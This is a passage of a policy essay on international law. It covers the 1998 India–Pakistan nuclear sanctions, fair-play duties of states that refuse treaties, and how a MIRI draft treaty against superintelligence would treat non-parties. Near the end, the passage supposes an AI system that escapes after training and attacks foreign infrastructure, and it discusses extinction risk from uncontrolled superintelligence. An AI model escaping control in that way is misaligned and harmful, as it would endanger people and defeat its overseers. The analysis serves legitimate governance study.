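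The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) estimated that the American sanctions cost India $320 million, Pakistan $57 million and the United States itself $161 million. The Indian government's own estimate was much higher, at $1.5 billion. The figure for Pakistan is low despite the severe crisis there because the model measured only American sanctions, while the crisis came mostly from lenders' joint refusal to lend. Even the United States could do little economic damage to Pakistan without other lenders' help.

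Most of these measures were retorsion, since no state owes another aid or cheap credit. The blocked World Bank loans are harder to classify, because the Bank's founding agreement allows only economic considerations to affect its decisions. India and Pakistan could reasonably have argued that a nuclear test was not an economic consideration.

### How the sanctions ended

American farmers secured the first exception to the US sanctions. In July 1998 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt credit for food exports, and President Clinton immediately used the new law to let farmers compete for wheat sales to Pakistan. Later that month, his administration feared that Pakistan would default on its $32 billion foreign debt and said it would no longer oppose IMF loans to the country.

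In October Congress passed the Brownback Amendment, which let the president waive many of the remaining sanctions for a year. Clinton did so in November, citing "positive steps" by both countries (White House, *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, 1998). Six months after the tests, almost all the American sanctions were gone.

In 1999 Congress let the president waive the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan for the 1998 tests, without a time limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, the waiver would lapse for either country if it tested again. Congress therefore kept the threat of sanctions against new tests.

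After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan. His stated reason, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, was American national security interests. Pakistan still faced separate sanctions over its 1999 military coup. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) reported that Congress voted in October to let Bush waive those as well. By then the United States was at war in Afghanistan and needed Pakistan's help.

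The Glenn Amendment originally gave the president no power to waive its sanctions. Glenn's former aide Leonard Weiss attributed this to supporters' worry, when Congress approved the first version in 1981, that President Reagan would excuse a Pakistani test because Pakistan was helping the United States fight Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The worry was reasonable, since aid to Pakistan between 1982 and 1990 was possible only because presidents waived another nuclear law, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000).

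### What India and Pakistan changed

Neither country is known to have tested since May 1998. India's moratorium came before resolution 1172, though after the first American sanctions. According to the Embassy of India's *Statements on UN Security Council reaction to Pakistan nuclear tests* (1998), Vajpayee confirmed the moratorium in parliament on 27 May, so he could call the Council's request to stop testing "redundant". He called its appeal to end the weapons programme "unacceptable". Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told the UN in September that his country had also stopped testing.

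That month both leaders said they were prepared to join the CTBT within a year, though Sharif added that Pakistan would do so only if it was free from pressure. Neither country joined. The United States lost much of its standing to criticize them for this in October 1999, when its own Senate rejected the treaty.

India and Pakistan both took steps to tighten export controls in 1998 and later passed stricter laws. Those laws followed Security Council Resolution 1540, so the 1998 sanctions only partly explain the tighter controls. Both countries kept their weapons, and each now has well over a hundred warheads. They also ignored the Council's plea for restraint and fought a limited war in Kashmir in 1999.

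### Whether the pressure upheld a norm

On the more favourable reading, the pressure upheld a norm against testing. India had been ready to test before and had held back. Former president Ramaswamy Venkataraman said that international pressure led India to shelve a test in 1983, when he was defence minister, and again in 1995. After 1998 both countries knew the consequences of testing. Morrow and Carriere point out that a state that relied more heavily on foreign capital than India did would have even more to fear.

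The less favourable reading is that powerful states traded the norm for wheat sales, financial stability and an ally in Afghanistan. They dropped the sanctions without getting any warheads dismantled or either treaty signed. The 2008 waiver, which gave India access to civilian nuclear trade, fits this pattern. Morrow and Carriere also worried about the lesson for other governments, because a threat deters best when the government making it cannot easily back down, and Congress had shown that it would let the president back down.

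The absence of further tests cannot settle the matter, because India and Pakistan may not have needed any more. Vajpayee said in August 1998 that India could keep its deterrent credible without more testing, but experts disagreed about whether five explosions had given India enough data. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the Indian tests, said that the hydrogen bomb had performed badly and that India should test again. The government denied that the bomb had performed badly.

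Cabinet papers would be the best evidence. If they showed that Indian scientists asked for another test and ministers refused because they feared sanctions, that would strongly support the view that international pressure restrained India. If they showed that the scientists were satisfied with the 1998 tests, then India gave up little by accepting a moratorium, and the moratorium is weak evidence about the effect of pressure. A new Indian test would also show whether the United States would punish a country it now values as a partner.

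On the present evidence, each reading is mostly right about a different rule. The United States stopped penalising the two countries for having nuclear weapons but kept a penalty in place for any further test. Pressure probably helped preserve the pause in testing, though Morrow and Carriere thought the sanctions ended too soon to show how they affected policy.

### Paying a price and owing a duty

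The sanctions raised the economic cost of nuclear testing without making it unlawful. Pakistan's economic crisis would have been just as severe if everyone had agreed that its tests were legal. If Pakistan stopped testing to get its IMF loan back, its restraint is poor evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required.

India and Pakistan could have bound themselves by their own promises. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding, because France had intended to be bound. India seems to have avoided this result. Vajpayee called its moratorium voluntary and said India was willing to explore turning it into a "de jure obligation", which implies that it was not one yet. Pakistan's position is less clear, because Sharif called its moratorium "unilateral" and the French promise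 was unilateral too. But he made joining the CTBT a separate step and attached conditions to it.

A legal duty not to test would also have outlasted the sanctions. President Bush could lift the American sanctions on his own authority in 2001, but he could not have released India from an obligation to the Security Council. The Council has never withdrawn resolution 1172, so if its demand for an end to testing was binding, a new Indian test would be unlawful even if no government imposed sanctions.

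## Fairness and free riding as grounds for binding holdout states

India and Pakistan broke no treaty when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but they may still have treated other states unfairly, because the states that had given up testing presumably made India and Pakistan somewhat safer too. According to the fair-play principle, whoever benefits from others' restraint in a cooperative scheme owes the same restraint. If that principle is right and applies to states, a holdout state could have a moral duty it never agreed to.

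### Hart's argument and Rawls's conditions

The idea goes back at least to Plato. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains, Socrates suggests that to disregard his sentence would be to free-ride on his fellow citizens. H. L. A. Hart gave the modern argument in a 1955 article:

- Several people carry on a joint enterprise under rules.
- They restrict their own freedom by following the rules.
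- Someone else benefits from their restraint.
- So they have a right to that person's obedience when the rules call for it.

The beneficiary owes this obedience to the people who cooperated, even if officials enforce it. Hart thought this duty needed no consent. According to *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, he reasoned that the duty restores an equal distribution of freedom.

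John Rawls set stricter conditions in a 1964 essay. The scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it, and depend on all or nearly all of them cooperating. Cooperation must require some sacrifice from each person, and it must be possible to free-ride by sharing in the benefit without contributing. Finally, the person must have accepted the benefit, whereas Hart had required only that the person gain from it.

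Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, doubts that a duty of fair play arises only when a scheme needs nearly everyone to cooperate. If a neighbourhood bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, a resident who waters anyway takes advantage of those who obey, even if the pressure would hold with half the residents watering. So a holdout state cannot excuse itself on the ground that a scheme survives without it.

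### Benefits that nobody asked for

The best-known objection to the principle of fairness is in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours find a public address system and post a list giving each adult one day a year to run it. For 138 days other people play records and tell funny stories, and you sometimes open your window to listen. When your day comes, you would rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day for them. Nozick thinks you plainly owe nothing, because a group cannot create a debt by giving people things they did not ask for.

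Nozick objects that you may not owe a contribution even if you would gain more than you give up. You might gain far less than your neighbours and still have to spend a full day contributing. Or you might want them to adopt a different scheme, and cooperating with this one would make that less likely.

Simmons replies that the example does not count against the principle of fairness, because you received the broadcasts without accepting them. He contrasts you with Jones, who votes against digging a neighbourhood well and refuses to pay for it, then sneaks out every night to take water. Simmons concludes that Jones owes his share, even though he never consented, because he went out of his way to get the benefit.

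Requiring people to accept a benefit rescues the principle but greatly narrows its reach. Nobody can avoid clean air or national defence without moving away, so receiving them does not count as accepting them. Simmons allows that people can accept such a benefit if they take it willingly, know that a cooperative scheme provides it, and think it worth what they must contribute. He doubts that many citizens think of government in this way, and concludes that the principle binds very few of them.

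Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, argues that Nozick's examples work only because the goods in them are trivial. In his own example, the neighbours of a small territory have announced that they will massacre its people. The inhabitants set up compulsory military service, and one of them stays at home. He never asked for protection, but it is hard to deny that he is a free rider. Klosko holds that people can be obliged to contribute to a good they never accepted if it is indispensable to an acceptable life, worth the burden of providing it, and provided on fair terms.

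That seems right about the territory, but it leaves much to dispute, because supporters of any scheme will call its product indispensable. In *Reconfiguring Essential and Discretionary Public Goods*, Bieber and de Jongh think the line between essential and optional goods is intractable, partly because governments provide combinations of goods that serve both essential and optional purposes.

### From citizens to states

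Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law*, applies the principle of fairness to states and keeps its requirement that benefits be accepted. He argues that many existing states have a moral duty to obey international law because they accept its benefits, and that Simmons's doubts about citizens do not apply to states.

This argument has some merit. A citizen may never think about who maintains the rule of law, but a foreign ministry employs lawyers who know which rules protect its ships and embassies. And because there is no world government to credit for international law, it is natural to see the law as something states maintain together. Lefkowitz's test is whether a state believes it gains more from the whole legal order than it gives up, even if it loses on a particular rule.

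The fairness argument has force against a state that objected to a custom too late. The custom legally binds that state, which cannot fairly enjoy everyone else's obedience while disregarding the one rule it dislikes. The argument is much weaker against a state that is not party to a treaty, because a duty to obey the law does not extend to rules that do not legally bind the state.

Lefkowitz makes one exception, for benefits that a treaty's members can withhold. Suppose some states run a tsunami warning service for members only, and a non-party taps into the signal. Like Jones, it may then have a moral duty to follow the treaty's terms, although it has no legal one.

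If no state can be excluded from a benefit, a state that sincerely believes the benefit is not worth the burden has no duty of fairness to contribute, even if its judgement is foolish. It is not exploiting anyone, because it would be content to see the scheme collapse. But a free-riding government would claim the same. Lefkowitz acknowledges that the motives of states are obscure, which also makes *opinio juris* hard to prove.

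### Ten states and a shared sea

Ten states dump waste in a sea they share. Each can stop at a cost of 4, and each state that stops makes the sea cleaner by an amount worth 1 to every state, including itself. If all ten stop, each gets 10, pays 4, and nets 6. If one refuses, it gets 9 and pays nothing, while the other nine each get 9, pay 4, and net 5.

Refusing always serves a state's own interest, because a state that stops loses 4 and gains only 1 from its own effort. The nine still have good reason to carry on without the holdout, so it can count on them, which makes its conduct look like exploitation.

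Hart would say the holdout owes its share. Its gain from joining is well above the burden and equal to everyone else's gain, so Nozick's complaint about the person who benefits least does not apply. For Simmons and Lefkowitz, more depends on the holdout's attitude. It has probably accepted the benefit if it builds beach resorts and advertises the clean water, knowing why the water is clean, but it has not if it would sincerely prefer that everyone went on dumping. Klosko would ask whether people could live acceptably with a dirty sea, and the answer might be yes if they only swim in it and no if they depend on it for food.

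A holdout state might offer to contribute in its own way, say by paying for a clean-up fleet. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, allows such substitutes in many small schemes. For example, a runner who refuses to help clear the neighbourhood paths can bake cakes for those who do. Klosko does not allow them for indispensable goods, because people overrate their own contributions and, if everyone chose what to give, the good might not be produced at all. He would settle disagreements by democratic vote. States have no comparable procedure that gives people an equal voice, so his case for insisting on the rules is weaker for states, and a generous substitute deserves consideration.

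### When the good needs everyone

The good could instead be safety from a new virus. Each of the ten states has a laboratory that could make one, and a virus from any of these laboratories would certainly escape and spread worldwide. Safety is worth 10 to each state, and giving up the research still costs each state 4. No state is safe unless all ten give up the research.

| States that restrain | Sea: each restrainer nets | Sea: each refuser nets | Virus: each restrainer nets | Virus: each refuser nets |
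|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | – | 6 | – |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

A state that refuses in the virus case is not a free rider, because its refusal destroys the benefit it would otherwise enjoy without contributing. Klosko makes the same point about an imaginary country whose defence needs every citizen to serve. If one person fails to serve, the country has no defence for anyone to free ride on.

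Refusing is also no longer profitable. On these numbers, a state that trusted the other nine would gain 6 by joining, so its refusal needs another explanation. It may fear that a rival will cheat and leave it with a loss of 4, it may think the laboratories are safe, or it may have more to lose than the others. If it loses 12 by giving up the research, joining leaves it 2 worse off than having no agreement. Most writers think fairness cannot require it to join at a loss, although Koltonski (2016) argues against them in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefits Proviso Mistake*. Its refusal would still deprive each of the other nine of a gain of 6.

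The holdout might profit from the others' restraint in a different way, for instance by becoming the only country left in the field and collecting all the patents. This benefit is incidental to the scheme, and Simmons denies that such benefits create a duty to join. But a state that waited for its rivals to withdraw and then rushed in would look more like Jones.

Suppose ten states each run a laboratory that has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 percent. If nine close their laboratories, it falls to 1 percent, and the holdout gets most of the possible reduction in risk without closing its own. The holdout is then a free rider as well as a source of danger. But if each laboratory had a 95 percent chance of causing a disaster, closing nine would only reduce the risk from near certainty to 95 percent. The fairness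 argument therefore weakens as the danger from one state acting alone approaches certainty. If the holdout does wrong in that case, it must be mainly because it endangers other people.

### The duty not to endanger others

A duty not to endanger others does not depend on whether the holdout has received any benefit. It would apply even if there were no scheme and the other nine laboratories were still running. Lefkowitz allows for such a duty, holding that someone who honestly rejects a scheme owes nothing in fairness but still acts wrongly if failing to contribute necessarily violates other people's basic rights. Even Nozick, who thinks groups have no rights beyond those of their members, holds that people may stop a very risky activity in self-defence.

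This duty may also apply to the shared sea. The state that keeps dumping gains a net 3 and leaves each of the other nine worse off by 1. If dumping counts as harming them, they can object without first proving that the dumper accepted a benefit.

It is hard to decide how much risk is too much. Airlines and dams endanger people who never agreed to them, but hardly anyone thinks they should all close. A 1 percent chance of a worldwide epidemic is surely too much. For smaller dangers, the answer presumably depends on how large the harm is, how hard it is to avoid and whether the people at risk share in the gains.

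Nozick raises a harder problem, in which each activity is tolerable by itself but all of them together are not. Suppose the world could tolerate one of the laboratories but not ten. Nine states close theirs and the tenth keeps its own open. Because the others have closed, the remaining laboratory poses only a tolerable risk, so running it does not breach the duty not to endanger others. The tenth state still seems to act wrongly, because it took the one available place for itself. Klosko says that if a country needs only half its adults for military service, it should choose them by something like a lottery, and no one may simply excuse himself.

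Fairness therefore helps most to justify binding a holdout state when the danger from that state alone is small, while the duty not to endanger others helps most when the danger is large. In *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, Klosko (2004) argues for combining principles in this way to explain why citizens should obey the law, since a theory that uses several principles is stronger than one that relies on only one.

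Neither ground gives the coalition everything it wants. A state with excellent containment might meet its duty of care without joining the scheme or following its rules. It might also deny that its laboratory is dangerous. Self-serving bias makes this denial suspect, but both sides can be biased, as Klosko says of neighbours who disagree about a fair contribution. Nozick also holds that whoever prohibits a risky activity must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages. This requirement is reasonable for ordinary activities with modest risks, but much less so for an activity that could kill millions.

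### A natural duty of justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls proposed a duty that everyone has without doing anything to acquire it. It requires people to support just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help set up new ones when doing so is not too burdensome.

Some critics think that a general duty to help others is what moves us in Klosko's examples. They hold that if people desperately need protection and only cooperation can provide it, it is wrong not to help, whether or not one has benefited. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, answers that this leaves out reciprocity. If Anne lives under a country's protection, Ben lives outside it, and neither contributes to its defence, Anne is more to blame, and a general duty to help others does not explain why.

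Klosko also says that any natural duty must identify the people who can claim it and justify the burden it imposes. The first requirement is easy to meet in the virus case, since the disease would reach everyone and nobody is in Ben's position. The second is harder. A passer-by must pull a drowning man out of a swimming pool even if it ruins her shoes, but most people would not blame her for staying out of a burning building that is about to collapse. Similarly, a duty to help protect the world might require a state to give up 4 but not to ruin its economy.

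A state that closes its own dangerous laboratory is ending a threat it created, not rescuing others. The right to refuse a dangerous rescue does not include a right to endanger others for one's own benefit. The limit on how much a rescuer must sacrifice therefore protects a state much less when that state is the source of the danger. The duty of justice adds most to the case for binding a state that is not the source, for example when other states ask it to pay for inspections or share data on new diseases.

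Rawls's condition that an institution must "apply" to someone is awkward for a coalition, as the attention it gets in Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) suggests. Nine states cannot make their agency apply to a tenth just by announcing that it does. Searl avoids the problem in *A Normative Theory of International Law Based on New Natural Law Theory* by starting from a common good of all humanity that states can secure only by complying with international law. That supports obeying existing law but does not make a treaty law for a non-party.

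### What a fair scheme owes the holdout

The fairness argument is weaker against a state that refuses unfair terms than against one that refuses fair ones. Klosko thinks people's obligations end once a scheme distributes its burdens and benefits unfairly. Simmons would reduce the duty instead, so that someone who receives a small share of the benefit owes a small share of the work. Lefkowitz holds that fairness cannot oblige even a legitimate state to carry out a clearly unjust treaty it has ratified, just as a member of the Mafia cannot owe it to his colleagues to commit murder.

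Sharing costs fairly need not mean making identical sacrifices. In the shared sea example, suppose stopping costs one state 8 because it has few other places to put its waste. It would net 2 while the others net 6. The total cost is now 44, which is 4.4 each if split equally. If the other nine each pay the tenth state 0.4, every state nets 5.6. A coalition that refused to make this small payment would have trouble accusing the tenth state of unfairness.

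States also need a real say in the rules. Klosko imagines neighbours who trim the trees on their street and then tell Clara, who likes the result, to paint the firehouse red. The trees may benefit her more than the painting burdens her, but the neighbours chose jobs that suited them and gave her no choice. Blakesly, in *Theories About International Law*, observes that states absent when international law took shape sometimes challenge its claim to be universal, although they more often attack particular rules. A real say does not require a veto. A state that had a fair hearing and lost the vote has a weaker complaint than one that was simply handed the finished text.

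Last, the states that lead the scheme must restrain themselves. Suppose two of the ten exempt themselves and tell the other eight to stop dumping. The two leaders each get 8 and give up nothing, while the other eight each net 4. If one of the eight refuses, it nets 7, the same as each leader then gets. The leaders can hardly call it a free rider, since they are also dumping while others stop.

### Holdouts with a fair complaint

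India's charge that the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates is strongest on how the treaty chose which states could keep nuclear weapons. It let the five leading states keep theirs because they had tested them before a cutoff date, rather than choosing by lottery or another fair procedure. India's refusal to join the 2017 nuclear ban weakens the charge.

Pakistan's position in the 1970s and 1980s resembles that of the wary state in the virus example. It offered to give up nuclear weapons if India did, and fairness does not require a state to disarm while its main rival remains free to arm. Israel is closer to a free rider, since its neighbours have all promised not to build nuclear weapons and it gains from every promise they keep. The secret weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya give Israel good reason for distrust, but they do little to excuse it for not making the same promise to the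 neighbours that kept theirs.

The United States had a reasonable complaint about the cost of the original rules on deep seabed mining, but that complaint has been much weaker since the 1994 agreement changed them. Its case also fits the fair-play principle unusually well. Other countries' companies are holding back until the International Seabed Authority permits mining, which leaves more of the best sites for an American company that does not wait. That company has to go out and take the minerals, as Jones took the water, whereas Nozick's broadcasts reach people uninvited.

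South Africa had no complaint of this kind about the rule against apartheid. The rule protected people whom the government was wronging, and did not divide the burden of producing a common benefit among states. The government would have owed those people that protection even if every other state had practised apartheid.

The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons places nearly all of its burden on the nuclear-armed states that reject it, but that is a poor objection by itself because their weapons create the danger. Those states do have a serious reason to insist that everyone disarm together, because disarming while a rival stays armed would be dangerous. They cannot object that nobody consulted them, since the United States, Britain and France boycotted the talks.

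## A treaty restricting AI and the states that stay outside it

The drafters of a treaty restricting AI must decide what its members may do about a state that refuses to join. The fullest answer so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They offer it as a starting point for negotiators and concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

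The United States and China would run the coalition. At first, only they would sit on its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that handles inspections.

### What the draft does about non-parties

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Each also promises to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to stop such development in non-party states. MIRI's *Summary* explains that signatories do not themselves have to enforce the ban on non-signatories.

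These duties all fall on parties, so the draft does not claim to bind a holdout, but some of its wording is less careful. Article I provides that "only Parties" may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article XII refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" the treaty's articles, which a non-party cannot do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online version from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on the same danger, describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law". A government lawyer would probably reword both passages as statements of what the coalition will not tolerate.

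The treaty would put pressure on non-parties first through trade. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment. Parties would need the technical body's permission to sell them other advanced chips, which are defined broadly enough to include the processors in modern phones and laptops. Non-parties could still rent the coalition's chips remotely under monitoring, though the commentary suggests the coalition could ban that too. In a separate post, MIRI adds import bans on AI services from non-parties and restrictions on raw materials. Researchers who moved to a non-party to escape the rules would risk arrest. States that joined would get supervised computing power, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs.

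Article XII of the draft lets parties take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else, whether or not they have joined the treaty, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, parties should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force.

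The article also requires that force be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. Parties may not use it to take territory or change a regime, and they must publish their reasons and the conditions under which they will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

A party can leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Under Article XV, it can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

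### Whether the training limits would keep holdouts few

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. It bans any training run above 10^24 operations and caps further training of an existing model at 10^23. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

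The ban is deliberately strict because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train.

A limit on computation keeps the number of capable holdouts small only while powerful AI needs a lot of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. A 2023 American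 executive order had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A treaty that banned only runs above that level would have missed some of the world's best models.

The table shows what a threefold annual fall would mean for a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026, assuming a 100-day run on H100s working at half their top speed.

| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed |
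|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | About 11,600 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 1,300 |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10^24 | About 140 |
| 2032 | 1.4 × 10^23 | About 16 |

By 2032, a computing cluster small enough to escape monitoring could reproduce a 2026 frontier model. MIRI describes a cluster of that size as typical of a well-funded university laboratory.

This calculation probably overstates how fast research would progress under a treaty. The threefold rate comes from a world in which thousands of researchers build on each other's work, and the draft would ban much of that research in member states. MIRI thinks a holdout with few chips would need many years of its own research to cancel the coalition's advantage. Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so denying a country chips would also slow its work on algorithms.

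Governments have not begun to negotiate a treaty restricting AI, and every year of open research before one starts makes it easier for a country to refuse it. An essay in Persuasion warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, and that terrorists might eventually obtain them. As that point approached, refusing to sell chips would achieve less, and the coalition behind the treaty would rely more on sabotage and force, which are much harder to justify legally.

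### Refusing to trade

Refusing to sell chips is usually retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, so the coalition would not need to show that the holdout had broken any law. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or other specific duty requires it. The court therefore found that the American embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention, though it did violate a friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1956.

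Before banning exports of AI chips to a holdout, the coalition's members would have to check what they had promised it. Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules forbid most export bans but allow exceptions to protect human life and essential security interests. China brought a complaint there in 2022 against American controls on advanced chips, and the United States replied that the organisation could not judge matters of national security. A panel had rejected that view in a 2019 case about Russia, though it left governments wide discretion. A ban on AI chips would have a good chance of fitting one of the exceptions.

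The best precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If its parties had cut production but kept trading freely, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. Article 4 therefore required parties to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties, and later to stop exporting to them. It also provided for bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. No government challenged these rules under world trade law, and every UN member eventually joined the Protocol.

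Under the Protocol, a non-party that showed it was meeting the limits could trade on the same terms as a party. A government that disliked the treaty could therefore avoid the trade bans by cutting its use of the chemicals. MIRI's draft has no general rule like this, although its commentary suggests something similar for Taiwan, which accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT. If any state could buy chips by keeping to the training limits and admitting inspectors, a holdout would have much less reason to complain, because it could protect everyone else without accepting the authority of a council run by the United States and China.

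The Protocol's parties also made joining affordable. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help them pay. China and India joined soon afterwards. This makes it hard to tell how much the trade bans contributed to the Protocol's success.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in ozone-destroying chemicals left countries outside the treaty free to buy nearly everything else. The draft treaty's controls on ordinary advanced chips could deprive a country of phones and hospital equipment. A coalition that wanted to rely on the Montreal precedent would do better to restrict only AI chips and the machines that make them.

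Refusing visas is also normally retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves is less clearly lawful, because international law generally protects them from seizure. Even lawful pressure may fail. Sanctions in 1998 hurt Pakistan badly, but neither Pakistan nor India gave up its nuclear weapons.

### Sabotage

If the coalition hacked into a holdout's data centre and corrupted a training run, most governments that have taken a position would consider this a violation of the holdout's sovereignty. The coalition would therefore need a legal excuse.

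The coalition could call the operation a countermeasure only if the holdout state had already broken a rule that bound it. Exceeding the limits of a treaty it never joined would not break such a rule, so the coalition would probably have to rely on the duty to prevent harm abroad and show that the holdout had failed to take reasonable care.

Even then, the coalition would normally have to ask the holdout to stop and offer it negotiations. The countermeasure would have to be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible. Temporarily blocking access to the chips would fit these conditions better than erasing a finished model. Physically wrecking the chips could count as force, which a countermeasure may never involve.

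Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to punish any defector more severely than would be proportionate to its gain. This makes sense as deterrence, since the first state to build a controllable superintelligence could gain enormously. Such punishment would be difficult to carry out through countermeasures, which must by law be proportionate to the harm done by the breach. A state that never joined the agreement is also hard to describe as a defector.

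The coalition might instead plead necessity, which does not depend on any wrong by the holdout. A state may set aside one of its duties if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Hungary used this plea in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case to justify abandoning its work on the Danube dams. The International Court of Justice rejected it because the environmental dangers were too uncertain, but said that a distant peril may count as imminent if it is "certain and inevitable".

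A government could argue that it met this test if it thought superintelligence was almost sure to kill everyone, but the argument would be much harder to make if it put the chance at one in ten.

### Force

The UN Charter allows force only when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of the draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because a superintelligence could emerge quickly.

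Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. If the model later escaped and destroyed another country's power grid, the damage might be as bad as that from bombing, but the government that allowed the training would not have chosen it. Lawyers are starting to work on such cases. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) deals with intention and causation. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, published in October 2026 on the AI and law blog Future of Citizenship, discusses the use of force against rogue AI.

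Case law on intention does not help the coalition, because a reckless AI project is not aimed at any country. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 and said it was defending itself, partly against Iranian mines. The International Court of Justice rejected that defence in 2003, in part because the United States had not shown that the minelaying was aimed specifically at it.

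Many governments accept that a state may strike first against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the Caroline, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Far fewer governments accept force against a danger that is still developing. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that it said would produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A UN panel of senior statesmen concluded in 2004 that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Council, reasoning that allowing one state to strike preventively would mean allowing all of them to.

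The coalition's best argument would be that imminence depends on whether this is the last chance to act. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that governments judging imminence should also consider how likely an attack is, how large it would be and whether they will have another opportunity to stop it. Britain endorsed this approach in 2017. An uncontrollable superintelligence would pose a very large threat, and there would very likely be no later opportunity to stop it. However, Bethlehem was writing about terrorists who intended to attack.

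Suppose engineers in a state outside the treaty warn that a system due to finish training next week will probably break out and attack foreign infrastructure. Their government orders them to continue and refuses to talk, and the UN Security Council is deadlocked. The coalition would then have a serious argument for striking, though it would have to stretch "armed attack" to include extreme recklessness. It would not have that argument for bombing a data centre that was only half built.

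Article XII cannot fill this gap. The parties may agree among themselves not to complain about each other's strikes, but they cannot give away the rights of a state that has not joined. If the article conflicted with the Charter, the Charter would prevail. If the article authorised force beyond self-defence, it might also conflict with the peremptory ban on aggression, which would make the whole treaty void, including the training limits and inspections. A court would probably try to avoid this by reading the article narrowly, but the drafters could remove the risk by making the article expressly subject to the Charter.

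The commentary on Article XII cites several precedents, including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that powerful states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but not that other states accept such attacks as lawful. The commentary also omits the Security Council's condemnation of the Osirak bombing.

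### Whether a risk of extinction changes the rules

The proposers think that ordinary limits on force do not suit the danger of superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and the world has survived those failures. It might not survive a single superintelligence. They therefore compare the creation of one by a state outside the treaty to a mass nuclear exchange. The law of self-defence generally assumes that a victim will survive to respond to an attack, and that courts can settle compensation later. Neither assumption would hold after extinction, so the proposers have a point when they argue against waiting to be attacked first.

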